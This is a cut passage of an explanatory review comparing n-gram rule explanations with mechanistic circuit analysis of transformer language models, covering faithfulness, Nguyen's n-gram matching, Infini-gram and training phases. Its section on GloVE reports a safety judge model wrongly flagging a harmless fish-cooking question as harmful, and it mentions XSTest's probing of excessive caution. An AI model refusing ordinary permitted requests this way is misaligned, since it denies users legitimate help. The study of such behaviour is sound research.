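# Rule-based explanations and mechanistic interpretability of large language models: what each can establish

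## Two ways to explain a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that could come next. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions fit a large body of text, so developers do not write the rules for these predictions by hand. Researchers have taken two main approaches to explaining how the resulting model works. Some describe its behaviour with short, readable rules, such as "after these words, expect that word". Others trace the internal parts that produce a prediction and alter them to see what changes, which is called mechanistic interpretability. The two approaches lead to different kinds of claims about a model, which need different kinds of evidence.

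### How a transformer predicts the next token

Before a model processes a text, a separate program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then outputs a next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the tokens so far. To produce a longer text, the surrounding software picks one token from the distribution, appends it and runs the model again.

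Most large language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. At the start, this vector encodes little more than the token itself. Each layer of the model then computes an update and adds it to the vector, which becomes a running total of the layers' contributions. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Many interpretability studies use GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with about 124 million weights, 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to score every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities.

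Attention heads move information from one position to another. From the running vector at each position a head computes three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value, by multiplying with three matrices of weights. It compares the query q at the current position with the key kᵢ at every position i up to and including the current one, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values vᵢ:

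aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

output = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

If the prompt "The mayor of Vancouver speaks" is split into five tokens, a head's query at "speaks" might score 3 against the key at "Vancouver" and 0 against the other four keys. Real models also rescale these scores before the next step, which this example omits. Since exp(3) is about 20 and exp(0) is 1, "Vancouver" receives about 20/24 of the attention, or 83 per cent, and the head's output is mostly the value from that position. Another matrix maps the output back to full length, and the model adds the result to the running vector at "speaks". GPT-2 small has 12 such heads in each layer.

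Feed-forward layers alternate with the attention layers and work on one position at a time. They pass the running vector through simple units called neurons and add the result back to the vector. So a feed-forward layer at "speaks" can contribute something about Vancouver only by using information that an attention head has already brought there.

The numbers that a model computes for a particular input are its activations, as opposed to the weights, which stay fixed after training. A single activation seldom has a clear meaning. Researchers therefore look for features: directions in the space of activations that they can treat as one unit of meaning, such as "Canadian city". One tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum

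x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

in which each d is a feature direction from a large dictionary and each f is the strength of that feature on the present input. Training penalises the use of many features at once, so that only a few strengths differ from zero for any given token. Some part of x is always left over as error.

### One prediction, explained twice

Suppose that a model gives "English" the highest probability after "The mayor of Vancouver speaks". *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses the pattern "Vancouver ... speaks" to illustrate the form a rule can take. This example and the account by components below are teaching examples, not measurements of a real model.

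The simplest rules come from counting. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and an n-gram rule predicts the next token from how often each token followed a short pattern in the training text. If "Vancouver speaks" occurs 40 times in that text and "English" follows 30 times, the rule gives "English" a probability of 0.75. The rule no longer applies if another word separates "Vancouver" from "speaks". A skip-gram rule allows such gaps, so "English" becomes more likely whenever the current token is "speaks" and "Vancouver" appeared somewhere earlier. Replacing the token "Vancouver" with the feature "Canadian city" lets one rule cover many cities, but the rule then needs an exception for Montreal. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule, because "English" now depends on the absence of "Montreal", which would suppress that prediction. If a text names both cities several times,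 the prediction may depend on which pattern occurs more often, which makes the rule a counting rule.

A component-level explanation might go as follows. At "Vancouver", early feed-forward layers add features such as "Canadian city" and "English-speaking place" to the running vector. At "speaks", they add a feature for "the name of a language comes next". An attention head in a later layer builds its query from the language feature and its keys from the place features, attends from "speaks" to "Vancouver", and copies the information about English to "speaks". The layers after it convert that information into a high score for the token "English".

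Such a subset of components and connections, said to carry out one behaviour, is called a circuit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides the work into two steps, finding the smallest responsible part of the model and then interpreting it. A list of heads without the explanation about cities and languages would complete only the first step.

An experimenter can test each step in the story by changing activations while the model runs. An ablation replaces a component's activation with a neutral value, such as zero or the average over many inputs. If ablating the attention head makes the probability of "English" collapse, the head mattered to the prediction. Patching replaces the activation with the same component's activation on another input. The experimenter runs the model on "The mayor of Paris speaks", saves the head's output and inserts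 it into the run on the Vancouver prompt. If the prediction changes to "French", the head carries information that distinguishes the two cities. That information could be the city's name, its country or its language, and this experiment alone does not show which. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an intervention can establish that a component matters and still be consistent with several accounts of what the component does. To decide between these accounts, researchers have to derive from each one a prediction that the others do not share.

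Anyone can test the rule on new sentences without examining the model's internals. But the rule doesn't show that the model contains a corresponding step, and there is no reason given to prefer it to a dozen other rules that also fit the prompt. The component account does locate the step, if the interventions support it, but only for one prompt or one family of prompts. The model may well use a different circuit when "Vancouver" appears in a sentence about ice hockey.

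Component accounts can also be incomplete as accounts of mechanism. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of induction heads, which allow a model to continue "A B A B A" with "B", whatever tokens A and B are. Some heads find an earlier "A", and others attend to the token that came after it. Some researchers accept only a complete causal path from input to output. To meet that standard, the account would also have to explain how the model recognises the sequence as a repeating pair, and how it gets from attending to "B" to predicting it. The example also shows a weakness of explanations based on n-gram counts, since no count for those two tokens could yield the prediction if "B" never followed "A" in the training text.

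### Description and explanation

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) distinguishes the form of a prediction, which is how it depends on the context, from its selection, which is why one rule applies when several fit the same prompt. For a context that ends in "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed those three words in the training text, another drops "tired", and another accepts any word in its place, so that "the brown dog" counts too. Each rule yields a somewhat different distribution over the next word. Nguyen's procedure computes all of these distributions and keeps the one closest to the model's own prediction, so it can choose a rule only after the model has made that prediction.

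Nguyen calls the result a description, meaning that it approximates the model's predictions one at a time, after the fact. An explanation, in his usage, gives reasons, so it lets us say in advance when and why a particular rule will match the model. He claims only that his own rules describe the model, even though the best of them give the same top prediction as a 160-million-parameter model on nearly four-fifths of the tokens in simple children's stories.

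The caution seems right. With hundreds of rules to choose from, a close match on any one token may be partly due to the length of the list, and a method that had to name its rule beforehand would not have this advantage. Still, foresight in Nguyen's sense differs from finding causes. A statistician might learn to predict which rule will match without knowing anything about the model's internals, and an experimenter might find an attention head that matters on one prompt but be unable to predict what the model will do on the next.

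### Agreement, faithfulness, coverage and compactness

Agreement is how often an explanation and the intact model give the same output. It applies to explanations that one can run, such as a list of rules, and a simpler model or rule set fitted to imitate another model's outputs is a surrogate. Older work on rule extraction speaks of fidelity. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, writes it as

fidelity = 1 − Prob(rules(x) ≠ network(x))

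for x drawn from a set of test inputs. Accuracy has the same formula with the correct answer in place of the network's, and Zhou shows that the two can conflict. Where the network makes a mistake, rules that copy the mistake gain fidelity and lose accuracy, and rules that correct it do the opposite. Anyone who wants to understand the network should keep fidelity, he argues, because rules that outperform the network cannot reveal how it works.

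An explanation is faithful to the extent that it names the causes of the model's output. High agreement with the model does not guarantee faithfulness. Suppose that 95 of 100 test prompts mention cities where most people speak English, the other five mention Montreal, and the model answers all of them correctly. The rule "after 'speaks', predict 'English'" agrees with the model on 95 prompts but leaves out the city, which the answer depends on.

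More varied prompts would expose that rule, but there are unfaithful explanations that no set of prompts can expose. For example, two models could give the same answer for every city in the world. The first stores each city's language directly. The second stores a country for each city and a language for each country, and combines them. The explanation "find the country, then its language" matches both models' answers but is faithful only to the second model. Patching can distinguish them. Replacing the activation for "Canada" with the one for "Brazil" makes the second model switch to "Portuguese", whereas the first has no such intermediate activation to replace.

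In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) identify the assumption behind any use of agreement as a test of faithfulness, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They report this as a working assumption of the field without defending it, and the two models above are a counterexample. A weaker version of one half still holds, because an explanation that gives a different output from the model is wrong for at least that input.

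Jacovi and Goldberg also separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Their worst case is a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation of that forecast. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. In one of their examples, a system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights help people make better decisions, because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, but they have no bearing on how the model reached any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg do not think explanations should have to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must diverge from it on some inputs, and an all-or-nothing standard would reject every explanation. They call for grading faithfulness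 by degree, either by model and task or by region of the input space.

Researchers have not settled how to measure those degrees. They use various proxies, each with its own assumptions, and the results can differ between tasks or models, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). In circuit research, a common proxy is the circuit faithfulness score, which is the share of a behaviour that remains when the experimenter replaces everything outside the circuit. If the intact model prefers "English" to "French" by a margin of 4 and the circuit alone does so by a margin of 3, the score is 75 per cent. The name slightly overstates what the score measures, because the score compares outputs, as agreement does, although under an intervention.

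Coverage is the share of inputs, behaviours or components that an explanation accounts for. The review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) uses the term completeness for coverage of inputs, defined as the ratio of inputs that the rules cover to all inputs. Compactness is the size of an explanation, which for rules means how many there are and how many conditions each one has. It is needed alongside the other standards because a table that listed the model's output for every possible context would have perfect agreement and full coverage, but nobody could learn anything from reading it. Identifiability is whether the evidence and the chosen criteria single out one explanation, since even a compact explanation that scores well may have equally good rivals.

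### Where the two approaches came from

Rule extraction is the older of the two. Zhou traces it to Stephen Gallant, who in 1988 used a simple neural network as the knowledge base of an expert system and wrote a routine that derived if-then rules from it. Many methods followed in the 1990s. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) classified them and set out criteria for judging their results. Some methods used only a network's inputs and outputs. For example, the TREPAN algorithm, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995), queried a network and built a decision tree from its outputs. Other methods derived a rule for each unit and then merged the rules, so rule extraction sometimes examined a network's internals even thirty years ago. Interest declined after the 1990s, perhaps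 because interest in neural networks did, and has since revived. Most of the methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed suit shallow networks, which are very different from transformers.

Circuit analysis began separately, in computer vision. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's decision. He and several colleagues moved to the AI company Anthropic and began applying the approach to language models in 2021. They aimed to reverse-engineer a transformer as a programmer might reverse-engineer compiled software. By then, language-processing researchers had been analysing the internals of language models for about five years, but the newcomers took little notice of their work.

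Partly for that reason, the word "mechanistic" has no settled meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe find that it can refer to research that establishes causes inside the network, any research that looks inside the network, work by the community that formed around Olah's programme, or all research on interpreting AI. This can lead to odd classifications, as when one popular guide counted patching as mechanistic but the paper it credited with the technique as non-mechanistic. Probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read information out of a model's activations, existed long before the label but now often carries it, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) observes. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) adds that the field still has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. The narrow causal sense is the useful one for weighing evidence, because it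 commits a researcher to a claim that an intervention could refute.

Advocates of rules want explicit statements that people can read and check, rather than someone's impression of a few examples. Friedman and colleagues want to derive such statements from the model's weights. Advocates of circuits reply that only intervention on the internals can reveal why a model produces its output. Hu and colleagues think that intervention without a precise hypothesis is also insufficient, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) rejects the opposition between behaviour and mechanism as misleading. People also disagree about whether either kind of explanation is useful in practice, but they don't divide into the same camps on that question.

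## Matching a model's predictions with n-gram rules

Anyone with a model's training text can count what follows each short pattern in it and compare those counts with the model's predictions. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, found that rules based on such counts agreed with the model on the top token 79 per cent of the time in children's stories and 68 per cent in Wikipedia articles. Both figures depend on a procedure that chooses a rule separately for each token.

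### Keep, drop or replace

Nguyen's rules look back over at most seven tokens and treat each of them in one of three ways. A rule can keep the token, drop it as though it had never been in the text, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any single token. He modelled these options loosely on attention: a head may attend to a token, ignore it, or respond in the same way to many different tokens in that position. Applying the options to a context produces a search pattern α, and the rule's probability for a next token t is

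R_α(t) = #{α t} / #{α ∗}

Here #{α t} is the number of places in the training text where t follows a match for α, and #{α ∗} is the number of places where any token does.

For the context "the tired dog", dropping "tired" means searching for "the dog" as two adjacent words, while replacing "tired" with a wildcard means searching for "the" and "dog" with any one word between them. The table below gives an example with invented counts and an invented model, in which only three words can come next.

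| Source of the prediction | "slept" | "ran" | "barked" | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | |
| "the tired dog" (10 matches: 8, 1, 1) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| "the dog" (200 matches: 40, 90, 70) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| "the ∗ dog" (50 matches: 25, 15, 10) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The last column gives the variational distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two distributions:

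d(p, q) = ½ Σₜ |p(t) − q(t)|

For the rule that keeps all three words, the distance is ½ (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.20. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common, and it equals the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. The wildcard rule's distribution is closest to the model's, so the procedure selects that rule. Both distributions have "slept" as their top token, so this prediction counts as agreement.

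The procedure selects the rule whose whole distribution is closest to the model's but scores it only on the top token, so the closest rule can still have a different top token from the model. In one of the test stories, a character called Roxy "loved to climb". After "Roxy loved to", both the model and the closest rule had "play" as their top prediction. That rule kept "loved to" and the full stop before the name, and replaced the name with a wildcard. A few words later, after "She", the model's top prediction was "would", while the closest rule predicted the verb that came next in the story. This counted as an error because rules were scored against the model's predictions, not the story's text.

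### The results

For the main test, Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. The collection is small enough (480 million tokens) to count all its n-grams. He then ran the model on 100 stories it had not seen, about 22,000 tokens, and searched for the closest rule at every token.

He compared several sets of rules. The smallest contains only suffix rules, which use only the last few tokens. A larger set also includes rules that drop tokens from the middle, and the full set adds wildcards. His baseline was a single back-off rule, which always takes the longest suffix that occurs anywhere in the training text, up to the length limit. The table gives the percentage of tokens on which the rule and the model had the same top prediction.

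| Rules | 1 context token | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | Average distance at 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 30.0 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 | 0.274 |
| Without wildcards | 30.0 | 53.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 | 0.335 |
| Suffixes only | 30.0 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 65.6 | 0.381 |
| Single back-off rule | 30.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 56.7 | 0.466 |

The 79 per cent in the headline comes from repeating the search with a different distance measure, the largest gap in probability on any one token. Nguyen points out that this gap is small when two distributions both spread their probability thinly over many tokens, even if they have little in common. The Wikipedia figure comes from testing a model with 1.4 billion weights on ten unseen stretches of text, each 2,048 tokens long. Agreement was 67.7 per cent with the largest-gap measure and 65.0 per cent with the variational distance. The single back-off rule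 reached 43.9 per cent, and allowing it more than four tokens of context made almost no difference.

The model predicted the true next token in the stories 69.6 per cent of the time. Nguyen calls the 78 per cent "perhaps a remarkably high figure" because the closest rule matched the model more often than the model matched the story. But the comparison is uneven, because the procedure uses the model's prediction to choose the rule, while the story's next token is fixed before the model makes its prediction.

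### Choosing the rule after the fact

A set of rules can match any model's top prediction every time if it has one rule for each token in the vocabulary, assigning that token a probability of 1. Nguyen raises this case and reports the average distances to rule it out. When a model divides its probability evenly between two tokens, a rule that gives one token all the probability is at least 0.5 away. Nguyen's average distance fell steadily as he enlarged his set of rules, reaching 0.274 for the full set. His rules therefore do much better than the trivial ones, although on average they still put more than a quarter of the probability on the wrong tokens.

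That still leaves the question of how much the choice itself contributes. Nguyen counts 378 distinct rules in the full set, and naming one item on a list of 378 takes up to log₂ 378 ≈ 8.6 bits. The model's loss on unseen stories is 1.11 nats, or about 1.6 bits per token. This is the average length of the message that would identify the true next token to someone who already had the model's predictions. The name of the rule can thus be more than five times as long as that message. (The conversion to bits and the comparison are simple arithmetic on his figures and do not appear in his paper.)

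The count of 378 also seems to be a mistake. For maximum lengths of one to six tokens, Nguyen gives 2, 5, 13, 34, 89 and 233 distinct rules. Recounting by the same conventions gives 377 more patterns of exactly seven tokens, for a total of 610, which would raise the limit to 9.3 bits.

These figures are upper limits. If a few rules are chosen most of the time, a code could give them shorter names, which would lower the average. By the same worst-case standard, naming the model's top token directly would take 15 bits, since the vocabulary has almost 33,000 tokens. Choosing among several hundred rules can therefore supply much, but not all, of the information needed to identify that token.

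The results table gives a more direct measure of how much hindsight adds. The suffix set and the back-off rule draw on the same list of at most eight rules, one for each number of tokens kept. The only difference is that back-off takes the longest suffix available, while the search takes the suffix whose prediction turns out to be closest to the model's. Agreement with the model is 65.6 per cent with the search and 56.7 per cent without it, so hindsight adds 8.9 percentage points even with so few rules. The gap is the same size on Wikipedia.

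Moving from suffixes to the full set adds another 12.4 points on TinyStories. The full set has both richer patterns and more rules, and the results don't show how much each contributes. Finding out would require building a selector that picks a rule from the context alone and testing its choices on new stories, which Nguyen leaves to future work. For now, a rule that can be stated in advance matches the model's predictions 56.7 per cent of the time on TinyStories and 43.9 per cent on Wikipedia. Given the size of the vocabulary, that is well above chance for a table of counts, but far below four-fifths. Better n-gram models than simple back-off exist, but Nguyen left them out to keep the rules simple.

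Some of the selected rules also match very little training text. For a Wikipedia passage about a music video, one rule matched only one place in the training data, and several others matched fewer than ten. A rule with one match always gives a probability of 1 to the token that followed it there. When the model is confident and the list of rules is long, a few such rules may fit the model's predictions by accident.

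Agreement between the rules and the model changed little with model size. Nguyen trained models of 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion weights for one pass over each dataset. The full set of rules matched their predictions on 77.9, 77.9 and 78.2 per cent of tokens on TinyStories, and on 63.8, 64.3 and 65.0 per cent on Wikipedia. The models' own accuracy rose by four to five points over the same range. This is some evidence that the match is not peculiar to the smallest model, but all three are tiny by current standards, and the test texts are stories and encyclopedia articles. Nguyen doubts that rules about literal tokens could describe how a leading model responds to a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. He speculates that rules about categories of words might describe more of a model's behaviour, but expects a compact set of them would be hard to find.

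### The longest match

Back-off improves with no limit on n-gram length and much more training text. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) builds such a rule. It finds the longest suffix of the prompt that occurs in the reference text and predicts from what followed that suffix. A table of all n-grams of every length would be too large to store, so the software uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in the alphabetical order of what comes after it. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore adjacent in the list, so the software can count them by finding the first and the last. The indexes cover 5 trillion tokens, and a prediction takes about a fifth of a second.

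With 360 billion tokens of reference text, the rule correctly predicted 47 per cent of tokens in new human-written documents, compared with 29 per cent for a rule limited to four tokens of context. Liu and colleagues removed reference documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents, so that the rule could not copy the answer. The rule was most accurate when it found a long match, exceeding 75 per cent for matches of 15 tokens or more. It was good at finishing words, stock phrases and names, such as "inity College" after "educated at Tr", but poor at recalling facts, for example when it had to produce the first token of a name.

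Unlike Nguyen's figures, these percentages compare the rule with text rather than with a model. Liu and colleagues also offer evidence that suggests the rule and models work differently. Among tokens to which Llama 2, a family of models from Meta with up to 70 billion weights, gave a very low probability, the rule predicted more than 20 per cent correctly. It predicted about half correctly when the reference text contained only one continuation for the matching suffix.

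They also mixed the two sets of predictions:

P(t) = λ P_rule(t) + (1 − λ) P_model(t)

where λ sets the weight of the rule. They measured the result by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a predictor is choosing between, so that 1 would be perfect. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, the mixture lowered perplexity on test text from 4.65 to 4.20. This closed 12 per cent of the gap to perfect prediction.

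If a model's predictions already reflected everything in the longest-match counts, mixing the counts in should not help. Llama 2 had different training data, so the rule may have helped it by supplying new text. But GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion weights, was trained on the same collection that the rule used, and the mixture closed 12 per cent of the gap for it too. So the counts contain information about the next token that even a model trained on the same text doesn't fully use. The counts also lack information that the model uses. When Liu and colleagues used the mixture to generate text freely, the rule sometimes inserted irrelevant tokens and the text went off course.

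In another test, Liu and colleagues let models continue a document and checked how often the longest match predicted the model's own words. Overall agreement was about the same as for human text and rose slightly with model size. With greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the model's top token, agreement fluctuated strangely with the length of the match. For the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, it fell sharply at lengths of 20, 24, 28 and 32, counting the predicted token. They suspect the cause is how transformers encode each token's position. Comparing the model with the rule revealed this regularity, but the rule can't explain it, and confirming their suspicion would require examining the model's internals.

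### Which predictions follow a rule

One of Nguyen's experiments helps predict when some rule will fit, although his procedure can't identify the right rule in advance. He trained the 160-million-weight model five times on the same stories, in a different order each time. He then gave all five models about 6,000 seven-token contexts from the training text, some unique and others very common. For each context, he measured how far apart the five predictions were and how close the best suffix rule came to them, using the same rule for all five models.

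Rules tended to describe predictions well in contexts where the five models agreed with each other. According to Nguyen, a linear fit on this agreement accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in the distance to the best rule, and 52 per cent for the rule that always keeps all seven tokens. How often a context occurs in the training text accounted for only 35 per cent of the variation in the distance to the seven-token rule, and some rare contexts had predictions that were both stable and close to a rule.

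Part of this relationship is guaranteed, because no single rule can be close to five predictions that are far from one another. By the triangle inequality, the rule's average distance from the predictions must be at least half their average distance from each other. Nguyen acknowledges that stability is necessary for a good fit; his new finding is that it also tends to be sufficient. The models may rely on something like back-off when their predictions are stable. Alternatively, the text in such places may leave little doubt about what comes next, as it does after "Once upon a", so that any competent predictor would end up near the counts. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Stability indicates that a closely fitting rule exists but not which rule it is, and measuring stability requires training the same model several times.

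### N-gram stages during training

Nguyen found that during training, his model's predictions first moved closer to n-gram rules with short contexts and then away from them. This happened for rules of up to four tokens, but the predictions were still moving closer to rules of six and seven tokens when training ended. He describes this as a curriculum in which longer and more effective rules gradually replace simple ones.

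Nguyen also used short contexts to devise a test for overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its training text and becomes worse at predicting new text. Developers usually detect overfitting by setting some text aside and checking when the loss on it starts to rise. Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-weight model on TinyStories for ten passes, enough to make it overfit, and evaluated it with only the last few tokens of each context as input. With contexts of two to seven tokens, the loss eventually rose even on the training text. He interpreted this as the model using its capacity to memorise long passages and losing the statistics of short ones. A developer could therefore stop training when the loss on short training contexts begins to rise, without setting any text aside. The test is useful whether or not n-gram rules describe the model faithfully, though Nguyen tried it on only one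 dataset.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied the stages in many more models. They analysed 1,418 snapshots from the training of models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. Most were transformers, including the Pythia series, a set of open models with published snapshots. The others used Mamba and RWKV, two designs that carry information forward in a running state instead of looking back with attention heads. For tens of thousands of words in web sentences absent from the training text, the researchers fitted a formula of the form

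log p_model(w) ≈ b₀ + b₁ log p₁(w) + b₂ log p₅(w) + b₃ s(w)

where p₁ is how common the word w is, p₅ is its probability given the previous four words, and s measures how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it.

Unlike Nguyen's search, this method can't pick a new rule for each token. It fits one set of weights b to each snapshot and applies it to every word. Michaelov and colleagues found that the fit was almost as good on words that they had not used to set the weights. They report that, at its peak, the formula accounts for between 86 and 98 per cent of the variation in the models' log-probabilities, depending on the model. The peak comes early in training, when word frequency has its strongest influence, so at that point the formula mostly describes a model that has learned which words are common. The fit then drops sharply, although it never falls below half after the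 first few dozen steps (slightly more for the two smallest models).

The same study found three phases in every model, although their timing varied. First, the weight on word frequency rises while the weight on the five-word pattern stays flat or dips below zero. Then the weight on frequency falls and the weight on the longer pattern rises, and finally both level off. Larger models move further from simple frequency than smaller ones. The fit also declines most in the largest Pythia models, during the period when they start to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues infer that these models are probably responding to more complex cues by then. If so, simple rules fit best when a model is least capable, which makes them less likely to extend to the strongest systems.

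A correlation with longer n-grams can also be partly a correlation with shorter ones. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) separates the two by splitting the probability of a token x given the previous token y:

log p(x | y) = log p(x) + PMI(x; y)

The last term, the pointwise mutual information (PMI), is how much y raises or lowers the probability of x. If "slept" makes up 0.1 per cent of all tokens but 2 per cent of those that follow "dog", the PMI is the logarithm of 20. A model that had learned only how common each word is would still correlate somewhat with the two-word statistics, because log p(x) is part of them. Michaelov and colleagues control for this by including word frequency as a separate term in their formula. Simple correlations between a model and one order of n-gram don't control for word frequency.

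Several papers from 2025 and 2026 support the view that models generally learn patterns that depend on short contexts before those that depend on long ones. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) finds that the Pythia models match two- and three-word statistics most closely at around step 1,000, very early in their training. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) defines a token's dependency length as the shortest context that gives the model 90 per cent of its full-context performance on that token. It finds that models learn tokens with shorter dependency lengths earlier on average, and that the trend continues to tokens that need more than 256 tokens of context.

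*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) gives a theoretical explanation for why training might proceed in stages. It shows that in a simplified transformer with only attention layers, solutions that use too little context are near-stationary points, where the gradient that guides training is close to zero. A model may therefore stay near a short rule for a long time before it finds a longer one.

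The short-context stage may have lasting effects. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) suggests that a model from Meta's open OPT series behaves roughly like a two-word model for a time, and that some of its persistent grammatical errors are connected with this. In one pair of test sentences, the ungrammatical sentence has an average perplexity of 96 and the grammatical one 1,351 when scored only by adjacent word pairs, so a two-word model would strongly favour the ungrammatical one.

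*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* reports a contrary result from 2026 experiments, in which transformers learned the most abstract patterns in their data first. The models had one layer, one attention head and vectors of only four numbers, and they learned an artificial grammar of five-token strings. Abstract patterns may become useful for prediction much sooner in a grammar made of a few large word categories than in English, so the result doesn't overturn the findings on natural text, but it suggests that the order of learning depends partly on the data.

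Michaelov and colleagues trained Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models of 130 to 169 million weights on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the models' log-probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93, even between different architectures. An n-gram rule that fits one of these models will therefore fit the others about equally well, although they process text differently. For models like these, a good fit reveals something about the task of predicting text but very little about how a particular model performs it. The models were small and their training was short, so larger ones may diverge.

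Models may still contain n-gram mechanisms. *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (Svete and Cotterell, 2024) proves that some kinds of transformer can reproduce any n-gram model exactly. Michaelov and colleagues also cite researchers who looked inside models and found neurons in OPT models that respond to particular n-grams, and small circuits in Pythia models that predict from the current token alone. Without such internal evidence, or a model in which researchers have planted a known rule, agreement between a model's predictions and n-gram rules does not establish the mechanism.

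### Rules for yes-or-no judgements

Rules can reach high agreement with a model more easily when it has only a few possible answers. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) fits rules to Granite Guardian, with 5 billion weights, and LlamaGuard, with 8 billion, two safety models that judge whether a text is harmful. The method, GloVE, starts by explaining individual verdicts. For example, the judge wrongly labelled the prompt "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. A separate language model proposes concepts for and against the verdict. A tool called LIME then estimates which words in the prompt influenced the judge, here "cut off" for harmful and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless. Another language model discards any concept that those words do not support. The resulting short explanation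 is that the prompt is harmful because of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, despite the culinary context and the genuine inquiry.

GloVE then groups similar concepts from many such explanations, gives each group a common label, and checks that the original concepts imply the label. Each resulting rule lists the concepts that lead to a verdict and any that weigh against it. Gajcin and colleagues found that the rules' fidelity to the judge across seven datasets ranged from 0.71 to 0.98 for Granite Guardian and from 0.57 to 0.97 for LlamaGuard.

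These figures are not comparable with Nguyen's, although they look similar or better. With two possible verdicts, random guessing would match the judge half the time, and a rule that labels every text harmful would do very well on a dataset in which nearly every text is harmful. One result suggests such an imbalance. When Gajcin and colleagues removed the check on the labels, fidelity to Granite Guardian on the SimpleSafetyTests dataset fell from 0.99 to 0.0. Rules that disagree with the judge on every text would agree on every text if their verdicts were swapped. That would be strange if the judge's verdicts were mixed, but expected if the judge labelled nearly every text harmful and the rules labelled nearly every text harmless.

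The choice of measure matters for the same reason. The study's baseline was GELPE, an earlier method that fits a decision tree to individual words. For LlamaGuard, GELPE had higher fidelity than GloVE on five of the seven datasets and equalled it on a sixth. On XSTest, a set of prompts designed to expose excessive caution, GELPE's fidelity was 0.63 and GloVE's was 0.60, but their F1 scores were 0.08 and 0.66. F1 combines the share of the rules' "harmful" labels that match the judge's with the share of the judge's "harmful" labels that the rules reproduce. GELPE's score near zero means that its rules and the judge rarely both labelled a prompt harmful, so most of the 0.63 must come from prompts that both labelled harmless.

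Gajcin and colleagues also tested the rules on altered prompts and found them stable, which they count as a strength. When they added unrelated text before and after each prompt in an OpenAI moderation dataset, the accuracy of the judge, Granite Guardian, fell by 0.29, while the rules' accuracy rose by 0.04. Stability is desirable in a safety filter, but these rules are supposed to describe the judge, so their verdicts should change when its verdicts do. If they don't, the rules no longer describe the judge on the inputs where a user would most need to know how it behaves.

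Finally, the researchers asked 18 colleagues at IBM to predict the judge's verdicts on ten XSTest prompts. Participants were right 60 per cent of the time after seeing GloVE's rules and 58 per cent after seeing GELPE's, a difference that was not significant. No group worked without rules, so the study can't show whether either set helped. Participants rated GloVE's explanations as somewhat more useful, but Gajcin and colleagues concede that participants struggled to understand the explanations.

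## Reading rules from attention weights

N-gram rules come from counts of the training text, but researchers can also derive rules from a model's attention heads. If the model is small enough, they can multiply the heads' weights out into a table of rules about tokens. These rules are claims about mechanism from the start, although researchers still have to check that the model behaves as the rules predict.

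### Tables of token rules

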